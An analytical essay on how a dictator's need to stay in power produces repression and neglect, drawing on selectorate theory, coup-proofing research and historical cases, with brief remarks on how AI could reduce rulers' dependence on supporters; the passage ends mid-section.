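# Why a ruler's need to survive can produce cruelty whatever his character, and what AI would change

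## What does it mean to say that a ruler's position makes him cruel?

An autocrat, or dictator, is a ruler whom people cannot remove through a free and fair election. Dictatorship has been the most common form of government in history, and many autocrats have relied on repression, which is the use or threat of force against the people they rule, from arrest to mass killing. Historians and political scientists disagree about whether the main cause is the person who rules or the position he holds. If the position matters most, a new ruler may behave much like the old one, but changing the position could greatly change how rulers behave. AI might bring such a change if it let a ruler do without most of the soldiers, police and officials he now depends on.

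The claim that a ruler's position makes him cruel means that repression would help almost anyone in that position stay in office. A mild man who inherits a dictatorship faces the same generals and the same chief of secret police as a harsh one would. Most formal theory of dictatorship starts from a similar idea. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) surveys the field and identifies a key assumption throughout it, that autocrats want what elected leaders want (to stay in office, to advance an ideology, to get rich) and pursue it just as rationally, but with far fewer constraints. Theorists assume this at the outset, so their models are not evidence for it, but a model can show that ordinary motives are enough to produce terror.

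The rival view is that cruel people rise to power and then act on their character. Seizing a state often takes betrayal and sometimes murder, and people unwilling to do either tend to drop out early. Both views therefore predict that dictatorships will have unusually many brutal rulers, so the number of such rulers can't show which view is right.

### Three kinds of harm

Instrumental cruelty is harm that a ruler inflicts because it serves some other end, such as staying in power. For example, in 1978, with Uganda's economy collapsing and its army restless, Idi Amin began a purge, the forced removal of members of the ruling group by dismissal, prison, exile or death. His vice-president, General Idris Mustafa Adrisi, had a highly suspicious car accident. Adrisi's supporters in the army revolted, Amin crushed them, and his troops chased the survivors into Tanzania. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans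 2008) recounts that Tanzanian forces later found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers where no Tanzanian troops had been. Tanzanian commanders concluded that these were executed mutineers, dumped there to look like battle casualties. Although Amin is notorious for personal savagery, these victims were men who could have overthrown him.

Gratuitous cruelty is harm that someone inflicts because he wants the suffering itself. The Roman biographer Suetonius says that the emperor Caligula told his executioners to kill by many small wounds, so that the victim would feel himself dying. Suetonius wrote some eighty years later, so the story may be inaccurate. Motives are also seldom easy to infer from acts, and even if the story is true, Caligula may have wanted slow deaths to frighten onlookers, which would make the cruelty instrumental.

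Neglect means letting people suffer or die because helping them brings the ruler nothing. Suppose the rains fail in a distant province. The ruler has stored grain but doesn't send it, because the herders who live there can neither keep him in office nor remove him.

A ruler's need to survive directly explains instrumental cruelty, but it doesn't explain gratuitous cruelty. His position also leads to neglect, for a different reason. According to selectorate theory, a ruler who needs only a few supporters has little reason to look after everyone else.

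### Bargains that nobody enforces

A politician who loses an election in a democracy can count on courts and the next election to limit what the winners do to him. An autocrat and his supporters have no such protection from each other. This creates a commitment problem, in which two sides would gain from a promise that neither can trust the other to keep. The ruler would like to promise his generals that he will never purge them, and they would like to promise never to oust him, but everyone involved knows that either side could break its word as soon as it became strong enough.

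Gehlbach and colleagues illustrate the point with a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and his co-authors. The members of a ruling group hold different amounts of power, and each wants only a larger share of the spoils. Any subgroup stronger than the remaining members can eliminate them. With two members, the stronger eliminates the weaker. With three members whose power is 3, 4 and 5, no one is eliminated. Any two could eliminate the third, but the weaker of the two knows that the stronger would then eliminate him.

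If a fourth member with power 10 joins, the other three, who have 12 between them, can eliminate him. They do so because he could crush any two of them and none of them could safely share power with him. Acemoglu and his co-authors compare this to the fate of Lavrentii Beria, the Soviet police chief whom his fellow leaders destroyed after Stalin's death. The members of the model don't hate each other. They eliminate the strongest member because he can't credibly promise to leave the others alone.

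Real dictatorships often settle matters this way. According to Svolik's count, which the survey cites, about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions, and about a third involved open violence.

### What a feared ruler cannot learn

A ruler in this situation wants to know who means him harm, but people who fear him hide their opinions. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, tells the story of the emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he had done. Greek cities sent him all their prizes for it, and dinner guests begged him to sing. Nero concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. Because he could command applause, he couldn't tell whether it was sincere. Wintrobe's "dictator's dilemma" is that the more a ruler threatens his subjects, the less he knows about what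 they think, and so the more he has to fear.

*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) models this. A ruler who calls out his security forces is certain to survive but gives something up by doing so. If he holds back, he falls if he is both unpopular and challenged by the opposition. Neither he nor the opposition knows whether he is popular, but both see a public sign of it, such as a cheering crowd. A popular ruler always gets cheers, and an unpopular one is more likely to get them the more repressive the regime is.

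Suppose a ruler starts with a 40% chance of being popular, and a popular ruler always hears cheers. If an unpopular ruler would hear them one time in five, hearing them raises the chance that he is popular to about 77%. If an unpopular ruler would hear them nine times in ten, hearing them raises it only to about 43%, so he learns almost nothing.

He can then err by acting against a threat that does not exist (a false positive) or by missing one that does (a false negative). In mildly repressive regimes the problem does not arise, because the cheers are believable and opponents who hear them stay at home. In very repressive regimes the ruler cracks down whatever he hears, because the cheers mean little and he already employs the police he needs. Between these extremes he may risk trusting the cheers. Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania did so in late 1989, but a crowd that party officials had assembled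 for him in Bucharest began to jeer, and he was dead within four days.

The model also qualifies Wintrobe's conclusion. Repression deprives a ruler of information, but it also prevents challenges, so a harsher regime doesn't necessarily make him less safe. It can still be very bad for harmless people, even if he bears them no malice, when force is easy to use and his information is poor.

### How rulers fall, and what happens to them

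How much a ruler has to fear depends on how rulers lose office and what happens to them afterwards. Goemans compiled the records of 2,130 leaders, democratic and autocratic, who held power in 164 countries between 1919 and 2003. Of those who left under their country's rules, such as through retirement, term limits or electoral defeat, 92% were safe a year later. Of those who left irregularly, mostly through coups, revolts and assassinations, only 20% escaped punishment, while 41% went into exile, 22% went to prison and 18% were killed.

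Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, in *Introducing Archigos*, extended the data to 188 countries and the years 1875 to 2004, with much the same result.

| How the leader left office | No punishment | Exile | Prison | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under the country's own rules | 93% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Irregularly, mostly through force at home | 19% | 43% | 18% | 20% |
| Through a foreign state's intervention | 22% | 54% | 22% | 1% |

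Exile makes up a large part of this, and it can be pleasant. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines retired to Hawaii, Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti moved to the French Riviera, and Amin settled in a villa in Saudi Arabia (Krcmaric 2018, *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*). Bashar al-Assad of Syria is reportedly enjoying Moscow's restaurants and luxury shops (Good Authority 2026, *Is exile a dead end*). A little under 40% of the leaders who lost power irregularly faced prison or death. That figure omits later punishment because the data stop one year after a leader's exit, so Augusto Pinochet of Chile counts as having gone free, though British police arrested him in 1998.

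Among autocrats, the type of regime strongly affects what happens to a leader after he loses power. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) found that 69% of leaders in personalist dictatorships, where one person controls appointments, policy and the security forces, faced exile, prison or death after losing power, compared with 37% in regimes run by a dominant party. When a dictatorship gave way to democracy, 80% of the leaders of party regimes avoided all three fates, compared with 36% of personalist leaders. Geddes and her co-authors suggest that this is the commitment problem again, because a personalist ruler leaves behind no strong party or professional army that could hold his successors to a promise of immunity.

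The danger to autocrats has also shifted from coups toward popular revolt. In the 1960s and 1970s, almost half of the autocrats who lost office fell to military coups. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Foreign Policy Essay*, put that share at under 10% in the decade to 2012, and report that the share who fell amid popular revolt had risen from 4% to 12% since the end of the Cold War.

In some countries the risk is extreme. Goemans and colleagues report that 64% of Haiti's past leaders were punished after leaving office. Between 1908 and 1915 one Haitian president died in an explosion, another was executed, and a mob dragged a third out of the French legation and tore him to pieces. They suggest that people may still seek the job because a contender who stays out of power risks persecution by whoever holds it, so standing aside may be no safer.

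These records show that rulers face real danger, but not that the danger makes them cruel, because their cruelty could instead cause the danger. A ruler who has killed many people's relatives is presumably more likely to be overthrown by force, and to be killed when that happens.

### A simple decision rule

The pieces fit together in a rule of thumb, which is only an illustration and much cruder than the published models. A ruler represses when

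*(fall in his risk of losing power) × (what he would lose) > (cost of repressing).*

Suppose a ruler believes that arresting 200 officers would cut his chance of losing power this year from 10% to 6%. In arbitrary units, losing office would be a loss of 20 to him, and exile would add 30, prison 100 and death 300. If he expects to be removed by force, then using the frequencies in the table, his expected loss on removal is 20 + (0.43 × 30) + (0.18 × 100) + (0.20 × 300), or about 111. The arrests are then worth 0.04 × 111, or about 4.4, to him, so he makes them if their drawbacks for him amount to 2. If the same ruler, with the same character, expects to leave under the rules, his expected loss is about 24 and the arrests are worth about 1, so he doesn't make them.

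The four factors in the rule are risk, stakes, drawbacks and information. Risk here means how much repression reduces the danger to the ruler. That amount can be negative, as when Amin's purge set off a mutiny.

The stakes of losing power depend on what would happen to the ruler afterwards. Albertus and Menaldo (2014), in *Dealing with Dictators*, found that outgoing dictators who kept their own constitution in force after democratization were less likely to be severely punished. Some evidence, though it comes from war, suggests that leaders respond to such prospects. In earlier work, Goemans argued that German and Russian leaders kept fighting the First World War when they already knew they were losing because they feared what would happen to them after defeat.

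Repression burdens a ruler with much more than police wages. *Political repression in autocratic regimes* (Bove, Platteau and Sekeris, 2018) lists growing public hostility, foreign sanctions, lost wealth, and the danger that security forces strong enough to protect the ruler will turn on him.

Who suffers depends partly on what the ruler knows. Suppose that only 20 of the 200 officers are plotting, and that each arrest lowers the ruler's payoff by 0.01. A ruler who knew who the plotters were would arrest only those 20, lowering his payoff by 0.2, and would be as safe as if he had arrested all 200. A ruler who doesn't know arrests all 200, including 180 harmless men. But better information can also lead to more arrests. The ruler who expects a safe retirement leaves all 200 alone when he can't tell who is plotting, and arrests the 20 when he can.

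The rule also allows for character. A squeamish ruler counts his own distress as another drawback of repression, and a suspicious one overestimates the risk. If a ruler enjoys others' suffering, that pleasure may outweigh the drawbacks, and he will then repress even with nothing else to gain. Both views can therefore accept the rule, but they disagree about whether differences between positions affect the result more than differences between people do.

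### Telling the two views apart

A ruler's character stays roughly constant while the threats to him change. If his position drives repression, arrests and killings should rise when he has more to fear and ease when the danger passes, but if his character drives it, they should stay at much the same level. Different rulers in the same position, such as successive heads of a regime who face the same army, party and enemies, should behave alike if position drives repression and differ widely if character does.

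Neither comparison fully separates a ruler's position from his character. Rulers create some of the threats they face, and often build the personalist dictatorships they run. Years in office may also change a man. Two rulers who fought their way to the same post may be alike because the fight selects for a certain kind of person. Sons who inherit the job, as Jean-Claude Duvalier did in Haiti, are a better test, but there are few of them.

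Dictators' choice of victims and methods also suggests a concern for survival. In *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, Goldring and Matthews (2021) studied elites in 16 regimes between 1922 and 2020. They found that dictators were more likely to purge the powerful comrades who had entered office with them than people who joined later. They also found moderate evidence that dictators preferred to imprison these comrades, because executing them might have provoked their supporters. A taste for suffering alone would not explain such care, though a cruel man who also wanted to survive would have good reason to take it.

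## Why does depending on a few supporters make a ruler treat everyone else badly?

A ruler needs people to command his troops, collect his taxes and arrest his opponents, and those same people could remove him. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Alastair Smith developed selectorate theory to work out what he must give these people to keep them loyal, and what that leaves for everyone else.

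Selectorate theory describes every political system with two numbers. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone who has some recognised part in choosing or keeping the ruler. The winning coalition, of size W, is the part of the selectorate whose support he must keep to stay in power. In a talk about *The Dictator's Handbook*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's popular book on the theory, Smith put the winning coalition of an American president at about 35 million voters. In North Korea, he said, people argued over whether seven or eight men really mattered (Carnegie Council, *The Dictator's Handbook*, 2011, transcript).

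A ruler can spend his revenue on two kinds of reward. Private goods, such as cash, monopolies and the chance to take bribes, go only to his supporters. Public goods, such as clean water, honest courts and a free press, benefit everyone. He keeps whatever he doesn't spend. The theory assumes that he wants above all to stay in office and, after that, to control as much money as he can.

### A hundred units to share

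Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) explain the choice between these rewards with a small example in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*. Suppose a ruler has 100 units to spend each year. If he spent them all on clean water, each person in the country would gain the equivalent of 2 units.

If he needs 10 supporters out of a selectorate of 1,000, he could instead give each of them 10 units in cash, which they would much prefer to the water. If he needs 500, the same money comes to only 0.2 units each, and they would rather have the water. At 50 supporters, they would value the two equally. If he needs more than 50, each unit he spends on water earns him more gratitude than a unit given in cash, even if he cares no more about his subjects' health than before.

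The ruler also has to beat rivals. A rival can offer his first year's entire budget to the people who help him take power, but he can't credibly promise them a lasting place, because once in office he will learn whom he likes and trusts and will drop some of them. This commitment problem helps the existing ruler, who has already chosen whom to keep. In the model, every member of the selectorate is equally likely to end up in the new ruler's permanent coalition, so a defector's chance is W/S. If S is 1,000, that chance is 1% when W is 10 and 50% when W is 500.

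The ratio sets the price of loyalty. Let *x* be the cash that the ruler pays each supporter every year, and suppose that supporters value a reward next year at 90% of the same reward today. A steady payment of *x* is then worth 10*x* in total, of which 9*x* comes after the first year. With cash as the only reward, the ruler must pay enough that

*10x = 100/W + (W/S) × 9x.*

The left side is what a supporter gets by staying loyal. The right side is the rival's first-year offer plus the chance of a place in his coalition later. With 10 supporters out of 1,000, *x* is about 1 unit, so the ruler buys the loyalty of all ten for about 10 units a year and keeps 90.

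If the same ten supporters came from a selectorate of only 20, a defector would have an even chance of keeping his place, and the ruler would have to pay each supporter about 1.8 units. A dictator therefore gains from having many possible replacements for his supporters. In the Carnegie Council talk, Smith called elections wonderful inventions for corrupt leaders, as long as everyone knows the result in advance. He said they remind officials how easily the ruler could replace them.

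With 500 supporters, the rival's best offer is clean water. A defector would still have clean water whether or not he kept his place, so he has little to fear from a change of ruler. The ruler therefore has to match the offer in full, which takes his whole budget in this simple version.

| Supporters needed (W) | Selectorate (S) | Cash each, if supporters get all 100 | Value to each of clean water, if it gets all 100 | Defector's chance of a lasting place | What the ruler must spend |
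|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 1% | about 10, on cash |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 50% | about 18, on cash |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 2 | 50% | 100, on water |

In the published model, each extra unit of either reward is worth less than the one before, so rulers supply some of both and the contrast is less stark.

### Free to neglect

People outside the coalition get nothing from the ruler with ten supporters, even though he has 90 units to spare. He need not be malicious to take what he can from them and ignore their needs. Smith summarized the theory in five rules for such a ruler: rely on as few people as possible, choose them from a large pool, tax everyone else heavily, pay the supporters well, and never take from the supporters to help the public. His example of paying supporters well was Robert Mugabe, who always paid his senior officers while Zimbabwe went through drought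 and cholera.

But the arithmetic shows only that this ruler can neglect people without losing power. He would be just as secure against his rivals if he spent the spare 90 units on clean water. He doesn't in the model because the theorists assume that he would rather control the money. When a ruler depends on only a few people, he has less pressure to treat the rest well, but how he treats them still depends partly on what he wants.

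Bueno de Mesquita thinks that institutions usually matter more than what a ruler wants. In a 2022 Harvard Growth Lab talk, *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, he pointed to Leopold II, who was king of Belgium and personal ruler of the Congo at the same time. He credits Leopold with early laws protecting women and children in Belgium, where the king needed broad support. In the Congo, Leopold relied on a small armed force, demanded a fixed income from ivory and rubber, and let his agents get it by mutilation and murder.

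This comparison is unusual among historical examples because the ruler is the same in both cases. But other things differed, since Leopold's Congolese subjects were a conquered people whom many Europeans regarded as inferior. Bueno de Mesquita answers that Mobutu Sese Seko, who was Congolese himself, later ruled the country in much the same way.

### When outsiders can organise

In the original theory, people outside the selectorate can hurt a ruler only by working less. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, gave them the power to revolt. Slightly simplified, people in their model rebel when

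*(chance that a revolt succeeds) × (gain from a new regime) > (cost of rebelling).*

Public goods affect both terms on the left. Some, such as free speech, a free press and the right to assemble, help people organise, which raises the chance of success. But public goods also make life under the present ruler better, which lowers the gain from replacing him.

Suppose that anyone who rebels loses 8 units, whether or not the revolt succeeds. Under a very harsh ruler, a revolt might have a 10% chance of bringing a gain of 60. The expected gain is 6, so people don't rebel. Under a very generous ruler, a revolt might have a 60% chance of bringing a gain of 10. The expected gain is again 6, and people still don't rebel. Under a ruler between these extremes, a 30% chance of gaining 40 gives an expected gain of 12, so people do rebel.

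A ruler with a mid-sized coalition can make revolt less attractive through either suppression or generosity. If he bans meetings and closes newspapers, a revolt's chance of success might fall to 15%. Even if people's anger raises the gain from success to 50, revolt is then worth only 7.5. Or he can improve their lives until the gain falls to 20, which makes revolt worth 7 even if their new freedoms raise its chance of success to 35%. In one of Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's numerical illustrations, revolt becomes a danger when the winning coalition has between 39 and 662 members. Rulers with up to 494 supporters prefer suppression, and those with more prefer generosity.

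Suppression also lets the ruler pay his supporters less. When he provides fewer public goods, private rewards make up more of what his supporters receive, so they have more to lose by defecting. The main drawback of suppression is economic, since healthy, informed people who can move about freely produce more and pay more tax.

Oil and foreign aid weaken that drawback because they bring in money without much work from the population. An economy in which machines did most of the work might have the same effect, which is why the theory comes up in debates about AI. Oil and aid also give people outside the coalition more to gain from taking over the state. A ruler with a small coalition and plenty of oil therefore faces more danger of revolt and has less reason to respond with generosity.

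In this model, suppression means withholding freedoms and doesn't include physical violence. Real governments, however, can seldom stop people from meeting without arresting, beating or killing some of those who try. If the theory is right, we should therefore expect rulers to neglect people outside the coalition most of the time, and to use violence against them when they look able to organise.

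Smith's example is Burma after Cyclone Nargis in 2008. By his account, the ruling general, Than Shwe, did little for the survivors and resold much of the foreign aid. When survivors sheltered in monasteries and schools, he sent the army to drive them back into the flooded areas. Smith infers from the army's actions that Than Shwe feared people gathered in one place could organise against him. Neglect alone would not explain the use of troops.

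### What happens when unrest grows

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the extension by separating cases in which unrest had grown over the previous five years from cases in which it had fallen. They measured unrest by demonstrations, riots, general strikes, assassination attempts and revolutions. They then looked at how freedoms had changed five years later in 108 countries between 1972 and 1994, and how the size of the winning coalition had changed in 134 countries between 1962 and 1999.

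In countries with growing unrest and a very small coalition, oil exports or aid worth an extra 10% of national income was associated with a drop in freedoms of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Where the coalition was large, such revenue had no detectable effect. The same increase in oil exports was also associated with small coalitions shrinking by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. These effects are in the predicted direction but modest.

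The theorists also predicted that oil and aid would make no difference to freedoms when rulers faced no growing threat, but the evidence for this is weaker. In small-coalition countries, oil was also associated with a loss of freedoms when unrest was falling, and the estimated effect was slightly larger than when unrest was rising. Perhaps rulers with oil suppress people before any unrest appears, but oil may also harm freedom for reasons unrelated to revolt.

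The index of freedoms was rough, combining a civil-liberties score with the number of radios, the number of general strikes and whether the country's tax revenue was on record. The results were similar with civil liberties alone, but neither measure includes the number of people the state tortured or killed. Bueno de Mesquita addressed cruelty more directly in his Harvard talk. He reported that torture becomes less common as the winning coalition grows and more common the longer a leader has been in office, even after allowing for lasting differences between countries.

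Visible unrest is also a poor guide to what a ruler fears, because a ruler who foresees a revolt will try to prevent it. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, therefore estimated the risks of revolution and of a coup for each country and year, using the leader's health and time in office, the economy and existing institutions. They found that rulers tended to widen their coalitions when the public was a greater danger than insiders, and to narrow them when insiders were the greater danger. The estimated risks predicted these changes at least as well as actual revolts and coups did.

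This supports the view that rulers respond to their position, often before anyone has acted against them. But it also means fear of the public can make a ruler more generous. Fear of insiders has the harsher effect, although the study measured changes in institutions and did not count victims.

Narrowing a coalition can be deadly for the people in it. A supporter who was sure of keeping his place would welcome a purge, since fewer people would then share the rewards. But few can be sure, so most would resist a purge they saw coming, and the ruler has to strike without warning. Saddam Hussein did so in July 1979, six days after becoming president of Iraq. He called the country's leading officials to a meeting, announced that he had discovered a plot, and read out 68 names. Guards led the accused out, and 22 of them were later executed. The officials he had not named began to cheer. Bueno de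 Mesquita and Smith note that the plot was probably fictional.

### Dictators who build schools

The theory does not easily explain dictators who repress their people and also make them much better off. Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, point out that China, Vietnam and North Korea had the same scores for W and S in nearly every year with data. Yet China and Vietnam grew rapidly and greatly reduced poverty, while North Korea stayed poor. South Korea and Taiwan had also invested heavily in education and industry under dictators who tightly controlled workers.

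Adding revolt to the theory doesn't solve this problem, because the model treats schools and a free press as a single good, though real rulers can provide more of one and less of the other. Between 1997 and 2001, Chinese state firms laid off more than 30 million people. Gallagher and Hanson describe how the authorities often gave striking workers the wages and pensions they were owed, and arrested the strike leaders.

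Gallagher and Hanson explain the East Asian record partly by the rulers' fear. The rulers of South Korea and Taiwan faced Communist rivals abroad and possible revolt at home, and had no oil revenue to rely on, so they needed a productive population that had something to lose. Gallagher and Hanson also argue that a coalition's membership matters as much as its size. Deng Xiaoping, who led China's market reforms from 1978, gave more influence to provincial officials who stood to gain from growth, without making the ruling group much larger.

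When the moderator of the Growth Lab talk raised the same cases, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith replied that a ruler who foresees a mass uprising may do better to widen his coalition than to crush the public. They added that small coalitions produce very uneven growth because they leave the ruler so much discretion. Deng used that discretion to enrich the country, whereas policies that kept Mao Zedong in power killed millions.

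The second answer fits the record, but it limits how much the size of the coalition can explain. Coalition size explains why neither leader had to care about the public. If two leaders of the same party can use that freedom so differently, their own aims and ideas must explain much of the rest.

### Is it the coalition, or just democracy?

In many dictatorships it is also hard to say who belongs to the coalition. Gallagher and Hanson's *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* argues that the theory's two central concepts are much less useful where formal institutions for transferring power are absent or count for little. Specialists on China, for example, have disagreed about how much say retired party elders and the army have in choosing leaders. If observers can identify the essential supporters only after seeing who brought a ruler down, they can't use the theory to predict how he would behave.

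A separate dispute concerned the statistics. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the four theorists reported that larger coalitions went with better health, more education and faster growth, even after controlling for democracy. But democracies have large coalitions, and the two measures had a correlation of about 0.8, which made their effects hard to separate. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) identified a mistake in how the book did this. The theorists first removed from the democracy score everything that coalition size could account for, then used only the remainder as a control. This attributed the shared effect of the two measures to coalition size, just as leaving democracy out would have done.

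Clarke and Stone reran the tests with the actual democracy scores. Of the book's 70 estimates, 28 were no longer statistically significant and another 5 were significant in the opposite direction. About half of the results survived, mostly in weaker form. The original method had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70 estimates. For example, the book had credited the largest coalitions with nearly 13.5 extra years of life expectancy, which Clarke and Stone judged more than four times too high.

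The four theorists replied in 2008. According to Gallagher and Hanson, the theorists accepted that their tests had been wrongly specified and ran new ones, which they said supported the theory. Gallagher and Hanson remained sceptical because the measures were crude. The original scale for W had only five values, and the one for S had three.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, have since built a finer measure. It generally did better than eight common indicators of regime type on 30 measures of what governments provide. But it combines the independence of election monitors, the independence of opposition parties, barriers to forming or joining a party, and whether succession is closed to outsiders. Most people would regard these as parts of democracy. A strong result could therefore mean that open competition protects people, however many supporters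 a ruler needs.

The new measure also generally did better among non-democracies alone. This is more useful evidence about autocrats because it reflects differences among them rather than the gap between dictatorship and democracy. But it mainly concerns what governments provide, so it is better evidence about neglect than about violence.

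## How does guarding against a coup lead to violence against the public?

The philosopher David Hume observed that an emperor might drive his subjects like beasts but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion" (quoted in Svolik, *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships*, 2012).

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, and weakening it may leave him unprotected. Political scientists call this the guardian problem. Of the 303 ousted autocrats Svolik counted between 1945 and 2002, cited by Bove and colleagues, 205 fell to a coup. Rulers try to prevent coups by coup-proofing, or arranging the army, police and appointments so that insiders cannot seize power. Several political scientists argue that these arrangements also make the state more violent towards people who have no part in any coup.

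### Depending on the secret police

Much of what a ruler's guards do is preventive repression, which means repressing people for what they might do before they have done anything to oppose him. In *Preventive Repression*, Dragu and Przeworski (2018) regard this as the main way autocrats keep power, and they model how it affects the relationship between a ruler and his security chief. The ruler depends on the chief's efforts, and the chief can exploit that in two ways. He can use his political influence to take a larger share of what the ruler gains from office ("politics" in the model), or he can enrich himself in ways that take nothing from the ruler, such as extorting merchants ("corruption").

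In the model, the ruler and his chief both do better, and the ruler is more likely to survive, when the chief can profit only through politics, not corruption. One reason is that a chief who lives on a share of the ruler's income loses it if the ruler falls, so he works hard to find plotters. He has less reason to do so if he can live by extortion.

Under the model, a ruler therefore has some reason to tolerate a security chief with real influence over him. In practice, such a chief may also be able to replace the ruler. The chief is hard to supervise because he works in secret and knows more about spying than anyone the ruler could send to watch him.

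### The techniques of coup-proofing

The political scientist James Quinlivan described the main techniques for preventing coups in a 1999 study of the Middle East. A ruler can build a second army beside the regular one, so that plotters need both armies to support them, or at least one to stand aside. If each commander has a 30% chance of joining a plot, and they decide independently, a coup that needs three of them has less than a 3% chance of getting them all. Each extra person the plotters approach may also report them.

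A ruler can have several secret police agencies with overlapping duties watch the army and one another. If one agency hides a plot, another can win the ruler's favour by exposing it. Rulers also recruit guards from their own family, tribe or sect, who may expect to suffer if the regime falls. *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* (Scharpf and Gläßel, 2019) cites Muammar Gaddafi of Libya and the Assads of Syria as reported examples. A ruler can also promote officers for loyalty and move them often, so that none builds a personal following.

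Some rulers guard against coups without most of these measures. Feaver, Brooks and colleagues (2019) note in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 26* that Hosni Mubarak of Egypt avoided a coup for three decades by bargaining with the army instead of splitting it up. Communist governments in Eastern Europe often kept a centralised security force and had party officials watch it.

### Loyalty or competence?

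Promoting loyal people usually means passing over some able ones. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argued in 2011 that a ruler may prefer this because able officials are more dangerous if they turn against him. Scharpf and Gläßel quote an officer in the Greek military police who said, "We don't want clever people. We want mediocrities."

A simple example, much cruder than Egorov and Sonin's model, shows the trade-off. Suppose that someone outside the security service plots against the ruler in 20% of years. An able security chief misses one plot in ten, which leaves a 2% risk, but he has a 12% chance of seizing power himself, for a total risk of about 14%. A mediocre chief misses half the plots, which leaves a 10% risk, but he has only a 1% chance of seizing power, for a total of about 11%. The ruler is therefore safer with the mediocre chief.

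If outside plots occur in 40% of years, the totals become about 16% with the able chief and 21% with the mediocre one, so the ruler should switch to the able one. But growing danger may make able men less reliable. According to Scharpf and Gläßel, the political scientist Alexei Zakharov expects skilled officials to do nothing when a ruler is in trouble, because they think any successor will need them.

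Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev reject the trade-off. They argue that a ruler should always hire skilled guards but limit the resources he gives them, and that he would hire incompetent ones only by mistake. Scharpf and Gläßel point out that nobody had systematically tested either theory, because key parts of both are hard to measure.

### Police who know less and kill more

Greitens, in *Dictators and their Secret Police* (2016), argues that a ruler must choose whether to guard against a coup or a mass uprising. He guards against a coup by dividing his security forces and recruiting them from a narrow group. But a single force drawn from the whole society is better at preventing an uprising, because it can collect information everywhere and combine it. A ruler who fears his generals more than his people therefore ends up with police badly suited to watching the people.

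Police organised to guard against a coup know less about the public, because rival agencies hoard information, spy on one another and send the ruler false reports, and agents from one sect or region have few contacts in others. They also have more reason to use violence, because agencies compete for the ruler's favour by showing zeal, and an agent who hurts people from another group faces less disapproval from his own friends and family.

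Suppose 50 people in a town of 10,000 are organising against the regime. Police with informers in every workplace might draw up a list of 100 suspects that includes 40 of the organisers. Police from another region might need a list of 2,000 to catch the same 40. If both forces arrest everyone on their lists, the first arrests 60 harmless people and the second arrests 1,960.

The main evidence comes from Taiwan, the Philippines and South Korea. While he ruled mainland China, until 1949, Chiang Kai-shek worried most about disloyal rivals and regional warlords. After retreating to Taiwan, he worried more about Communist infiltration and unrest, and *Dictators and their Secret Police* attributes his reorganisation of the police in the early 1950s to this change. According to Greitens, violence fell as the police became more unified and better informed. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines instead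 moved towards rival agencies, with a narrow group of trusted men at the top.

A well-informed police force is still harsh, but it may have fewer victims and choose them more accurately. People who know that informers are everywhere may also stay quiet without being beaten. Van Jackson, a reviewer in Feaver and colleagues, suggests that fear of informers could explain part of the fall in violence.

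Another reviewer, Joseph Wright, found the evidence hard to interpret because Greitens seemed to classify similar facts differently. She treated seven intelligence agencies in Park Chung-hee's South Korea as a sign of inclusiveness, but several new security organisations under Marcos as a sign of division. She also counted the merging of police commands in the Philippines and of counter-intelligence units in South Korea as evidence of division. Each judgement may have been right in its context, but without a fixed rule for classification, a researcher who already knows which regimes were violent could find the structure they expect.

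### Why officers volunteer for the work

A ruler who wants loyal but mediocre men still has to persuade them to spy, torture and kill. Scharpf and Gläßel studied why men accept such work, using the records of 4,287 Argentine army officers who graduated from the military academy between 1947 and 1975. Between 1975 and 1983, 152 of these officers served in Intelligence Battalion 601, the secret police unit at the centre of the kidnapping, torture and killing of thousands of Argentines.

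The army promoted officers or forced them out, and class rank at the academy strongly affected who was promoted. An officer near the bottom of his class had little chance of advanced training and a high risk of early retirement. He could prove his commitment by serving in the battalion, and many who did gained places at the army's Higher War School. Scharpf and Gläßel estimated that, after adjusting for background and training, an infantry officer at the top of his class had a 2.5% chance of serving in the battalion, compared with 9% for one at the bottom.

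This is strong evidence that a ruler doesn't need to find sadists to recruit torturers, because he can appeal to ordinary ambition by offering promotion to men with few other prospects. But even at the bottom of the class, about nine in ten officers never joined, and officers who had trained under earlier military governments were also more likely to join, so beliefs may have mattered too. The records show who entered the battalion, but not whether weaker officers were more violent once inside.

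Argentina also fits Greitens's argument badly, because the regime was very violent even though its secret police were fairly centralised. The junta made Battalion 601 the coordinating centre of its security forces, and other agencies had to pass their intelligence to it.

### Killing civilians to defeat insiders

Coup-proofing is most dangerous for the rulers who need it most, because trying to take commands away from rivals who are as strong as the ruler may provoke the coup he fears. Van der Maat (2020), in *Genocidal Consolidation*, argues that some rulers in this position use mass killing of civilians to defeat rivals they can't attack directly.

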